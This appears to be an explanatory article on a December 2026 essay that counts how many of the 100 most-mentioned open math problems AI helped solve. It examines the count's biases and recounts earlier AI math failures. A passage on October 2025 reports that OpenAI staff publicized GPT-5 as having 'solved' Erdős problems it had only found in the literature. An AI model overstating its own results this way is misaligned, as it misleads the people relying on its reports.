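# "Quantifying the mathocalypse": a December 2026 count of open mathematical problems solved by AI

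## The post and what it claims

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) is an essay about the surge of mathematical results that AI produced in 2026. Its author, who writes as djbinder, tries to measure the surge by counting how many of the most-discussed unsolved problems have been solved, and when. The essay appeared on 2 December 2026 on LessWrong, a forum for long discussions of reasoning and AI, as a copy linking to the original on the blog Defenses in Depth. A day later the LessWrong copy had eleven points from readers' votes and one comment, so hardly anyone there had publicly argued with it yet.

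The same username appears on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. There djbinder gives no real name but describes a job in biosecurity research at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and earlier work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a doctorate in physics. The blog is consistent with that background, as it also carries *The Four Pillars*, an essay on biological catastrophe by Snyder-Beattie, who heads the same grant-maker's biosecurity programme. The count seems to come from someone who trained in physics and works on pandemics. It is hard for someone outside mathematics to judge which theorems are deep, and djbinder avoids having to do so by ordering problems by how often papers mention them.

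In the first sentence, djbinder states the thesis that the most capable AI systems "have recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". Superhuman here means better than human mathematicians at solving problems that somebody has already stated. The thesis does not cover choosing the questions or building the theories in which they make sense, which mathematicians also do. The headline finding is that people and machines together resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems in about six months, more than were resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025. This finding compares total output, which can be superhuman even if no single model outdoes the best specialist on any given problem.

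The claim is also somewhat loose about who solved the problems. It refers to AI systems, but a few lines later djbinder cites dozens of problems solved "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance". The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, solved it on 20 November 2026, working with the company's internal Claude models. The thesis is easy to support if a person steering a model counts as AI, but counting only unaided AI work requires knowing who did what in each case.

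djbinder can find no precedent in the history of science. The nearest parallel on offer is the board game Go, whose professionals had to get used to losing to the program AlphaGo. But the parallel breaks down. Go players can carry on competing with each other however strong the machines become, because the contest is the point. Mathematics accumulates. A theorem stays proved, and a problem that a machine has solved is no longer there for anyone else to solve first.

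### Where the word comes from

The word "mathocalypse" comes from a blog post that djbinder links to, *The Mathocalypse* (7 October 2026) by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. The day before, OpenAI had published AI-written papers on 372 open problems (the October release), and one of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, posed by Subhash Khot, concerns the limits of approximation. For a large family of optimization problems, a standard method gets reasonably close to the best answer. The conjecture implies that getting even slightly closer is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a famous class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. His post opens with their nine-year-old son taunting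 her that a robot had solved the problem of her career.

Moshkovitz was already reading the paper that night, and Aaronson reproduced some of her messages. She found it impossible to read without AI help, complained of irrelevant citations, and called the central construction "some alien craziness", but she also thought there was a lot to learn from it. Aaronson consoled her that she had been right that the conjecture was true, when many colleagues doubted it, and that everyone else who cared about precisely stated problems was now in the same position. So "mathocalypse" began as a family joke with some grief in it. It referred to a catastrophe for mathematicians, though Aaronson thought the day had been one of the biggest ever for mathematics.

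Aaronson had been in this mood for weeks. On 15 September, after OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. If he proved another, it would be for enjoyment or edification. His thirteen-year-old daughter had joked that she had maybe two more weeks to become a mathematician.

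People have used the word "mathocalypse" more loosely since October. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, used it on 25 November for a single event, "the great Mathocalypse drop of October 6". djbinder uses it for the whole run of results over several months and the shock it gave mathematicians. Less friendly writers have also adopted it. By mid-October, Grossman (2026) had used a similar term that includes "slop" (slang for worthless AI output) in *Mathslopapocalypse*, and pointed out that OpenAI had withdrawn three of its papers within a day. *Mathocalypse* (Stewartson, 2026) is a newsletter that attacks the technology industry and describes the proofs as brute force.

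### Open problems and what resolves them

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof or a disproof. Anyone can make one up, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) remarked in September, giving the example of asking for digit number 10^(10^10) of pi. Tao thinks the vast majority of such questions deserve no attention, because the answer would not help us understand anything else, or because the question is too easy or too hopeless for anyone to learn from the attempt. He compared good problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, and warned that good problems could run short.

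A question is usually valuable because a respected person wrote it down and told others about it. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes open problems in roughly these terms, and adds that the proposer may even "stake their name on it as a conjecture". A conjecture is a statement that someone puts forward as true without being able to prove it. Every unsettled conjecture is an open problem, but some open problems are questions with no predicted answer. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed one of these in 2007, the Unitary Synthesis Problem, which asks whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation on its quantum bits in a reasonable time if it could consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. The October release settled the question with a yes. Aaronson reports that most people in the field had expected a no.

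Anderson, who teaches at Ohio State University, dwells on what an open problem is because anybody can paste one into a chatbot once it has been written out in full. His half-mocking recipe is to find a nice open problem, perhaps not a very famous one, give a model the statement and a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Open problems are an unusually easy part of mathematics to hand to a machine and to count, because they can be fully stated and it is clear when they have been solved. A good deal of other mathematical work, such as trying examples, guessing at intermediate claims and looking for the right definition, never takes a form that one could paste into a chatbot.

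Resolving an open problem means proving or disproving it. For example, the expression n² + n + 41, where n is a whole number from 0 upwards, gives 41, 43 and 47 for n = 0, 1 and 2. These are all prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide them. The first forty values of n all give primes, so someone who had worked through them by hand might well conjecture that the expression always does. But n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. This is a counterexample, a case that contradicts a general claim, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture no matter how many other cases fit it.

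Another claim about the same expression is that it always gives an odd number. Checking cases can't prove this because there are infinitely many, so a proof has to cover them all at once. One proof starts by writing n² + n as n × (n + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers. One of the two must be even, so their product is even, and adding 41 makes it odd.

The counterexample in this example is easy to find, but counterexamples in research can be enormous. One form of the Navier–Stokes question is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly, under a smooth outside force, must keep flowing smoothly. OpenAI's solution gives a smooth starting flow that breaks down in finite time under such a force. This is logically a counterexample to the claim that smoothness always lasts, but, as Aaronson notes, the solution runs to 166 pages. Most of the work in a case like this goes into proving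 that the flow does what its discoverer says.

Not every disproof comes from a counterexample. To refute a claim that something exists, one has to show that nothing of the kind is possible. Matrix multiplication is a recent example. Multiplying two matrices, here square grids of numbers with n rows each, takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The open problem was how low the exponent can go, and Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the answer was 2. In October OpenAI's papers included a method with exponent 9/4, a large improvement that left open whether a still faster method existed. In late November OpenAI proved that none does, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Ruling out an exponent of 2 took a general argument about every possible method, which Aaronson had never expected to be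 much easier than P versus NP, the most famous question in his field.

The weeks between the two matrix papers also show why a count of solved problems must exclude those with only partial progress, however impressive. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of that line. By the time Alpöge announced the full proof, AI had already cut the distance to 3/8, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in passing in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis requires a distance of zero, so the problem was still open. Such partial success is very common. In ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranked list whose current edition dates from 6 October, 243 of the 500 entries have the status "subcases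 solved" and still count as open. Another six have a claimed solution under review.

### What Lean checks

Traditionally, other mathematicians checked a proposed proof by reading it. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. The author, human or machine, types in the definitions, the statement to be proved and then the argument, in far smaller steps than a journal would print. The software accepts the proof only if each step follows logically from what came before, regardless of the author's reputation.

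The website Left to Solve runs entirely on this principle. It lists 57,410 open problems and invites people to set their own AI agents to work on them. An agent's answer counts only if it passes a proof checker. Only 1,939 of the problems, about one in thirty, already have the Lean statement needed to check an answer.

For some of the new results, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure without checking by computer. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson. Reading one line a second without sleeping, a person would need about 200 days to finish it.

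Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement as typed. It does not check statement fidelity, which is whether the typed statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. Suppose someone wanted to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n, but typed "for every n below 40". Lean would correctly accept a proof of the typed statement, which is true, even though the original claim is false. This error is easy to catch, but a statement from research mathematics may rest on long chains of definitions, and an error in one of them is much harder to see.

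A certificate doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof either. When Aaronson wrote about the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 7 October, it had a certificate, as did some, but not all, of the other results in the release. As far as he could tell, almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human.

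## How the post counts solved problems

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the ones their models fail to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark that gives every AI system the same 68 open problems, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". djbinder uses the 100 problems that papers mention most as a denominator and counts how many of them anyone has resolved, and when. Adamczewski and Bloom have a slightly different denominator in mind, the number of problems that somebody set an AI to work on. A count like djbinder's leaves out failed attempts and their cost, but it allows a comparison with the past because people were working on many of the same problems long before AI could help.

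The significance of a count depends heavily on the list of problems used. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the 1,179 conjectures left behind by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for setting problems, as ranging from minor curiosities to central questions. Thirty-two solutions from such a list could be major advances or minor results. Some problems are open only because one paper stated them and nobody tried them afterwards, and an AI that solves a hundred of these may just be the first to try. Ordering problems by number of mentions puts the neglected ones last.

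### The mention ranking

A ranking by mentions (the mention ranking) requires a list of problems and the names people use for them. A search for "Riemann hypothesis" should also include "RH", the abbreviation number theorists use. Two well-known problems share the name "Hadwiger conjecture", one about networks of points and lines and the other about covering a convex shape with smaller copies of itself, so a search for the name alone would add their mentions together. Other problems have no settled name, so a search may miss them even if specialists know them well.

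The next step is to go through the papers. SciLag's *What is Problem Mining?* describes a similar tool, though it is meant for browsing, not ranking. It periodically scans the full texts of papers on arXiv, where mathematicians commonly post their work before publication, and picks out those that discuss open problems or conjectures, with short snippets of the relevant text. To produce a ranking, one would have to match every snippet to a problem and decide whether to count papers or individual mentions. Counting papers seems safer, since a single long survey could otherwise move a minor problem far up the ranking by mentioning it many times.

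The top 100 and top 300 are the problems with the most mentions. djbinder uses the longer list to compare the kinds of solution that AI and people find, including how often they are counterexamples. Readers can't tell from the headline figures which papers the search covered, where the candidate problems came from or how the search handled shared names. These choices matter most near each list's cut-off. The Riemann hypothesis would be in the top 100 under any sensible rule, but a problem in 98th place might drop out if the search covered abstracts instead of full texts.

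Mentions measure attention, not difficulty or importance. A large field produces more mentions than a small one, and a question that is easy to explain turns up in the introductions of papers that have little to do with it. Many papers also mention a conjecture because they assume it. A theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" adds to the count even if its author never tried to prove the hypothesis. These mentions are still informative, because they show how much other work depends on the conjecture.

 

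Other rankings rely more directly on judgement. Epoch AI, a research organization, draws on mathematicians' opinions to sort the open problems in another of its benchmarks into tiers of significance, according to its *About FrontierMath*. ProofAtlas has AI models compare problems in pairs. Counting mentions is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to decide in late 2026, with the results already known, which problems had been important.

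It is hard to see how the gap between attention and difficulty could produce the jump. Some much-discussed problems may well have been easier than their reputation suggested, but they were just as easy for the people who worked on them before 2026, who had a strong incentive to solve them. Easy problems that get a lot of attention tend not to stay open for long. The gap does affect what each solution means, because the count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the problem ranked 100th.

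Problems that get more attention also get more effort. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results in the October release took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. OpenAI says that its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from this standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing. If AI companies spend the most on the most famous problems, the pace in the top 100 may not hold for problems that few papers mention.

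### Dates, partial results and credit

A resolution can have several dates. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, in 1998. A journal published it in 2005, and Hales and a team of collaborators finished checking it by computer in 2014. All three dates fall between 1992 and 2025, so the choice of date wouldn't change the total for that period, but it could change which year had the most resolutions.

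For 2026 the choice matters much more. Few of the new results have had time to be published in a journal, so a count by publication date would show hardly any jump yet. Counting by announcement is the only practical way to measure something so recent, but it includes results that may later fail. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues reported that 14 of its proofs had needed repairs, besides the three that OpenAI withdrew. Three out of 372 is under 1%, and the same rate among djbinder's 32 would remove less than one problem. People may find more errors as they read the papers.

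Moving the six-month window slightly might also change the total by one or two. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials can be undone. A window of exactly six months ending on 2 December would include the Jacobian result but miss the unit distance one by about two weeks.

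According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the October release, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%, or about 100. Counting special cases as full solutions would inflate the total by more than 40%. Leech and colleagues call OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis unprecedented if true, but a strict count of full solutions would exclude it.

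Partial results make up 30% of the full and partial solutions in the October release. If djbinder's 32 contained the same proportion, which is a pessimistic assumption, about 22 full resolutions would remain. That would be substantially fewer, but still more than five times as many in half a year as people had achieved in any whole year before.

The headline total includes every problem resolved in the period, whoever resolved it, so it doesn't need a rule for what counts as an AI result. djbinder's comparison of AI and human solutions does need one, because it's unclear where heavy AI assistance begins. Even at their record pace of four a year, people would have resolved about two of the problems in six months. The other 30 are more than one would expect from past human work, however the credit for them is divided.

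### The size of the jump

The 32 resolutions that djbinder counts in about six months outnumber those from the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier total was therefore at most 31, or about 0.91 a year. The recent rate is about 64 a year, at least 70 times the earlier rate.

The recent pace is 16 times that of even the best earlier year, which had four resolutions. If nobody solved another problem on the list for the following six months, the full year would still have eight times as many resolutions as that year.

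Luck could in principle produce many solutions in a half-year. To estimate how many, people usually assume that solutions arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The number of solutions in a given period then follows the Poisson distribution. If m solutions are expected, the probability of exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to k. People also use this distribution to model, for example, the number of calls reaching a switchboard in an hour.

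A rate of 0.91 solutions a year implies about 0.46 in half a year. The formula gives a 63% chance of no solutions in that time, a 29% chance of one and an 8% chance of two or more. It also fits the earlier record reasonably well. It gives a nearly 40% chance that a 34-year period will include a year with at least four solutions, so chance alone could explain the best year before AI.

The chance of 32 or more solutions in half a year is about 3 in 10^47. Even if people had always worked at their record pace, with two solutions expected every six months, the chance would be about 2 in 10^27. djbinder presumably chose these six months because so much had happened in them, which makes the comparison a little unfair. But even starting a new six-month period every month since 1992 gives only a few hundred others to choose from, and multiplying such tiny probabilities by a few hundred makes no practical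 difference.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the solutions are independent, because one idea can settle several problems. Suppose the 32 solutions came from only eight breakthroughs, each settling four problems. At the old rate of 0.46 per half-year, the chance of eight or more breakthroughs is still only about 3 in 100 million. Something must have changed in 2026, and the cause is fairly obviously AI, which produced or helped produce dozens of solutions.

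The rate of 64 a year describes only six months and is a poor basis for a forecast, because the list of problems is fixed. If people had resolved 31 of the 100 before 2026 and another 32 were resolved in the recent wave, at most 37 would be left, which would last about seven months at the same pace. However, the remaining problems are probably harder on average than the resolved ones, since neither people nor AI have resolved them so far.

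### What the ranking date does to the count

The most serious bias comes from when the list was made. A problem that stays open for decades keeps getting mentioned, while one solved early may be forgotten. A ranking made in 2026 can therefore favour problems that people failed to solve, which makes people's past record look worse than it was.

The following invented list of six problems shows the effect. Each count covers mentions from January 1990 to January of the year shown. For simplicity, papers in this example stop mentioning a problem as soon as it is solved. Problem E was first posed in January 2000.

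| Problem | Mentions a year while open | Solved | Mentions by 2000 | Mentions by 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | January 1995 | 150 | 150 |
| B | 20 | January 2002 | 200 | 240 |
| C | 12 | during 2026 | 120 | 432 |
| D | 10 | during 2026 | 100 | 360 |
| E | 15 | during 2026 | 0 | 390 |
| F | 8 | still open | 80 | 288 |

Someone ranking the problems in 2000 would put B, A and C in the top three. A and B were solved before 2026, and C was solved in 2026. Someone ranking the same problems in 2026 would choose C, E and D, all of which were solved that year. The later ranking exaggerates the contrast between 2026 and earlier years because it drops the two problems solved earlier and replaces them with two more solved in 2026.

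Ranking problems by mentions per year while they were open would put A, B and E on top and restore the two early successes. This ranking would also be biased, because the number of mathematical papers has grown and a problem of the same standing would now get more mentions a year than in 1990. Dividing by the number of papers published each year would reduce that bias. Another option is to compile a new top 100 each year from the papers available at the time, and count how many of those problems were solved soon afterwards.

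Papers still mention problems after they are solved, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. But a change of name can hide the later mentions. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which links certain curves to highly symmetrical functions, became the modularity theorem after mathematicians completed its proof in 2001, and a search for the old name alone would undercount its mentions. djbinder's ranking evidently includes some early successes, since the best earlier year has four solved problems.

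A late ranking could plausibly exaggerate the jump by a factor of two or three, but it would have to be wrong about most of the list to account for nearly all of the jump. Suppose that 30 of the 100 places should have gone to other problems that people solved between 1992 and 2025, and that these would have replaced a representative mix of the problems now on the list. The total for those years would rise from 31 to about 52, and the recent total would fall from 32 to about 22. The pace would still have risen 29-fold. Reducing the jump to tenfold would require reassigning about 65 of the 100 places in this way.

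Some problems are also too recent for people to have had much time to solve them. Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, so nobody could have solved it in the first ten years of the comparison. Suppose that in an average year before 2026 only 50 of the 100 problems were available, because the rest had not yet been posed or had already been solved. Thirty-one solutions in 34 years would then be about 1.8% of the available problems each year. In the recent half-year, 32 of at most 69 were solved, a pace of about 93% a year. This adjustment reduces the jump from 70-fold to about 50-fold.

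The surge in new papers may also have distorted the ranking. In August, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt 2026) described the start of a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs", and the October release alone contained 722 papers. If the mention counts run to the end of 2026, a problem could enter the top 100 partly because AI had solved it, since papers that explain, shorten or apply the solution would add to its mentions. The effect should be small for a problem with decades of mentions. For instance, four other papers in the October release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which would hardly affect that problem's ranking. A few dozen extra papers might matter for a problem near 100th place.

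A ranking that used only papers from before the wave would avoid this. *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (NunoSempere, 2022) took a similar precaution when estimating how likely conjectures were to be solved by 2027 and by 2032. Its data came from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022, so later events could not affect which conjectures were included.

### Problems that fall together

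Solving one famous problem can settle another. The Lindelöf hypothesis, which limits how fast the function in the Riemann hypothesis can grow along a certain line, follows from the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore have counted as two solved problems on a list containing both. Weaker results can also settle other problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier paper on the zeros also ruled out Siegel zeros "in passing". These are hypothetical zeros of related functions, and excluding them was a major goal in its own right.

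Errors can also spread between results that depend on each other. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but the same question about fractions remained open. The October release includes a 62-page proof that no method exists for fractions either. The proof relies on two other papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote the post. If either paper has a serious gap, so does the proof for fractions.

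ProofAtlas faces the same difficulty in its own ranking. It lets an important special case or generalization be ranked separately, but groups closely related questions into families and checks what happens when it keeps only the highest-ranked member of each. The same check would be useful for djbinder's count. If the 32 resolutions were all pairs of closely related problems, they would count as 16 separate achievements, still about 35 times the old pace. The true correction is probably smaller, because the earlier total also contains related problems. For example, Grigori Perelman's 2002 and 2003 papers proved the geometrization conjecture, which describes all three-dimensional spaces of a certain kind, and the proof also settled the Poincaré conjecture.

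These weaknesses could all be present at once. If 30 of the 100 places went to problems that people solved before 2026, about 22 recent resolutions would remain. Removing 30% of those as partial results leaves about 16, and merging the rest into pairs leaves about eight. The pace in the second half of 2026 would still be about ten times the pace between 1992 and 2025, even with no such deductions from the earlier period's total of 52.

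## The contrast with AI's earlier failures at mathematics

djbinder introduces the 2026 results by recalling two earlier moments. A few years ago people mocked the most capable models because they could not multiply reliably, and in mid-2025 the headline news was that AI had won gold at a competition for high-school students. Both memories are accurate. But the order suggests a single climb from arithmetic through school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis, and it is not obvious that multiplication belongs at the bottom of it. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly and can't prove anything.

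### Multiplication in 2023

djbinder's link for the multiplication failures leads to a research paper, not to any of the mockery. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested several large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. They included OpenAI's GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3, and the tests ran from January to May 2023. Besides multiplication, the models had to solve logic puzzles and pick the best subset from a list of numbers. All three tasks require a long series of simple steps.

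ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4% with two four-digit numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). Its accuracy also fell on larger logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues about a row of houses to work out who lives where and with what pet or car. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes each, but only 10% of those with four houses and four attributes each, and none with five of each.

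One possible explanation was that the models had seen too few examples. To test this, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a single task) on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but did very badly on larger ones. Its training included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit multiplication, yet it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit questions right.

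Training on fully worked solutions, with every digit product and carry written out, gave the same result. The researchers also spent about $90,000 on training for far longer than seemed useful, in the hope that the general method would eventually emerge, but it did not. They did not train on every case up to five digits because they estimated that this would cost $12 million without the written-out steps and $700 million with them.

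They attributed this to the models matching patterns from their training data instead of carrying out the procedure. The models were more likely to answer correctly when the intermediate calculations had appeared in training. They also tended to get the first and last digits right even when the full answer was wrong. The last digit is easy to guess because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

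I think the most telling result is that when a fine-tuned model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size it had not been trained on, its written working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. In those cases, the answer seems to have come from something other than the written working. Dziri and colleagues noted that they had no access to the models' internals, so they could show only a correlation between the working and the answer.

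### How small errors compound

The paper also has a mathematical argument, which is easiest to follow with an example. To multiply 347 by 286 on paper, one works out three rows and adds them:

- 347 × 6 = 2,082
- 347 × 80 = 27,760
- 347 × 200 = 69,400

The total is 99,242. Getting there takes nine one-digit multiplications, with their carries, and five column additions, so 14 steps.

Suppose a model makes one slip at the start. It works out 6 × 7 = 42 and writes down the 2, but carries 3 instead of 4. The next step is 6 × 4 + 3 = 27 and the one after that is 6 × 3 + 2 = 20, so the first row comes out as 2,072 and the total as 99,232. Every step after the slip is correct, and the wrong answer has the right first and last digits.

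If each step independently has a probability ε of going wrong, the probability of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 2%, a model would get all 14 steps right about 75% of the time. It would get 100 steps right only 13% of the time, and 1,000 steps about twice in a billion attempts. By this argument, a model that makes occasional mistakes would almost never complete a long piece of reasoning correctly.

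But compounding can't fully explain GPT-4's scores. An accuracy of 59% over 14 steps implies an error rate of about 3.7% per step. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes roughly 23 steps, so the same error rate would give an accuracy of about 42%, ten times the 4% that GPT-4 achieved. An accuracy of 4% implies an error rate of about 13% per step. This increase fits the pattern-matching explanation better, since longer numbers are less likely to resemble anything in the training data.

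The argument also depends on mistakes being permanent. In a second version, Dziri and colleagues include a probability c that a calculation becomes correct again after an error. If c is the same at every step, accuracy in a long calculation approaches c / (c + ε). They reasonably assumed that c was very small, because a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right answer by luck. With ε at 2% and c at 0.1%, accuracy falls below 5%.

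But a model can recover from mistakes by checking its work rather than by luck. If it has a 50% chance at each step of repairing an earlier mistake, the same formula gives 96%. The paper's theory was a good account of a reasoner, human or machine, that never checks its earlier steps, and the paper itself recommended combining models with planning tools and methods for refining their answers.

### Olympiad gold in July 2025

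The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading competition for high-school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose model, which worked under the students' time limits without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The model didn't attempt an answer to the sixth problem. Alexander Wei, one of its developers, regarded this as progress because earlier models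 would often make something up.

IMO coordinators officially graded the proofs from DeepMind's model by the same criteria as the students' proofs, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. DeepMind had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on approaching IMO questions. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

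djbinder describes this as "matching the world's best high schoolers", which is a little generous. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher than the AI systems and five had perfect scores. Still, the change from the year before was large. In 2024 DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, after two to three days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first. In 2025 its model read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the time limit.

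The Olympiad is a much better starting point than multiplication for judging what came next, because it tests the ability to find a proof. Wei roughly measured the progress by how long people spend on a problem. About a year and a half to two years earlier, his team had been testing models on school exercises that take a good student a second or two. An IMO problem allows 90 minutes, about 2,700 times as long. A research problem that takes six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, is only another 700 times longer. If the trend had continued, AI would have reached such problems between about October 2026 and March 2027.

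Hardly anyone drew that line at the time, and there were decent reasons not to. The line rests on one developer's recollection, and time is a poor measure of difficulty. A professional mathematician may take longer over a contest problem than a well-trained teenager, who knows that one of a limited set of techniques will work, an assurance that researchers don't have.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted a comment by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He pointed out that good research takes months or years, and listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said some or all of these might soon disappear.

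### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

djbinder's short history skips an episode that gave sceptics better ammunition than multiplication ever had. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved them. Bloom's site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, which is not the same as nobody having one.

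Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature but argued that finding them was still valuable. He had a point, because some of the papers were old or obscure and used different terms from the question. But the announcement had failed to distinguish finding a published proof from inventing one, which is a different skill.

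This mistake is much easier to make with an obscure problem than with a famous one. If someone had quietly proved the Riemann hypothesis in the 1980s, number theorists would have noticed. djbinder's use of the most-mentioned problems therefore protects well against repeating the mistake, but an announcement about a long list of minor problems needs a careful literature search first.

In the autumn of 2025, Litt began counting new papers that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in their title or summary. He found 12 or 13 in September and October. All but one were nonsense, and their style suggested that a language model had written them. Before such models existed, he could recognize a worthless paper in about ten seconds, but now it took several minutes because the introductions were so plausible.

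### What people expected in early 2026

Litt told this story in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, a podcast interview from 29 January 2026. The interview is a useful record of informed opinion just before the surge, because Litt followed the subject closely and gave numbers. He said that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as a low- or mid-tier IMO problem, which a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. He also said that when he asked models for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense.

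He thought that models were good at proving inequalities, where they could experiment by writing code, but "just not that good" at number theory or algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that equations define. The largest obstacle, in his view, was that no model could do a task that takes a person six months. He doubted that mathematics required anything that other demanding work doesn't, so he expected AI to become good at research if it learned to do such long tasks.

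His forecasts can now be compared with events:

| Litt's forecast in January 2026 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will probably resolve many mildly interesting conjectures by itself within a year | The October release alone covered 372 open problems |
| A 15% chance that someone proves the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November |
| At most one more Millennium Prize problem solved within ten years, by anyone | Two solved with AI's help |
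| No Millennium Prize problem solved autonomously by AI within ten years | The Riemann proof doesn't count, as Alpöge steered it; the Navier–Stokes solution depends on how one divides the credit |

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous questions, known as the Millennium Prize problems. By the start of 2026, people had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

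A proof alone wouldn't show that Litt's 15% forecast was wrong, but one this early is harder to reconcile with it. If the chance were spread evenly over the ten years, his figure would imply only about a 1.3% chance of a proof by 20 November 2026. He had based it mostly on the prospects for human mathematicians, who had a vague idea of what a proof might look like from a similar theorem of André Weil's. When the interviewer asked whether progress in AI had changed the figure, he said it had not changed much.

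In March 2025, Litt had also bet Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers by itself as good as the best few of 2025, at a similar cost to human experts. He gave odds of three to one, which implies a 25% chance of losing, and in the interview he still thought that figure was about right or slightly low. But in February, weeks after the interview came out and months before most of the famous results, he wrote that he now expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

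So the surprise of 2026 extended beyond people who had laughed at chatbots for bad arithmetic. Litt's description of the models was detailed and, as far as one can tell, accurate for those he could use in January, but he underestimated how soon it would be out of date. The two fields he had named as weak spots for AI, number theory and algebraic geometry, included the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture.

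### What the early failures showed

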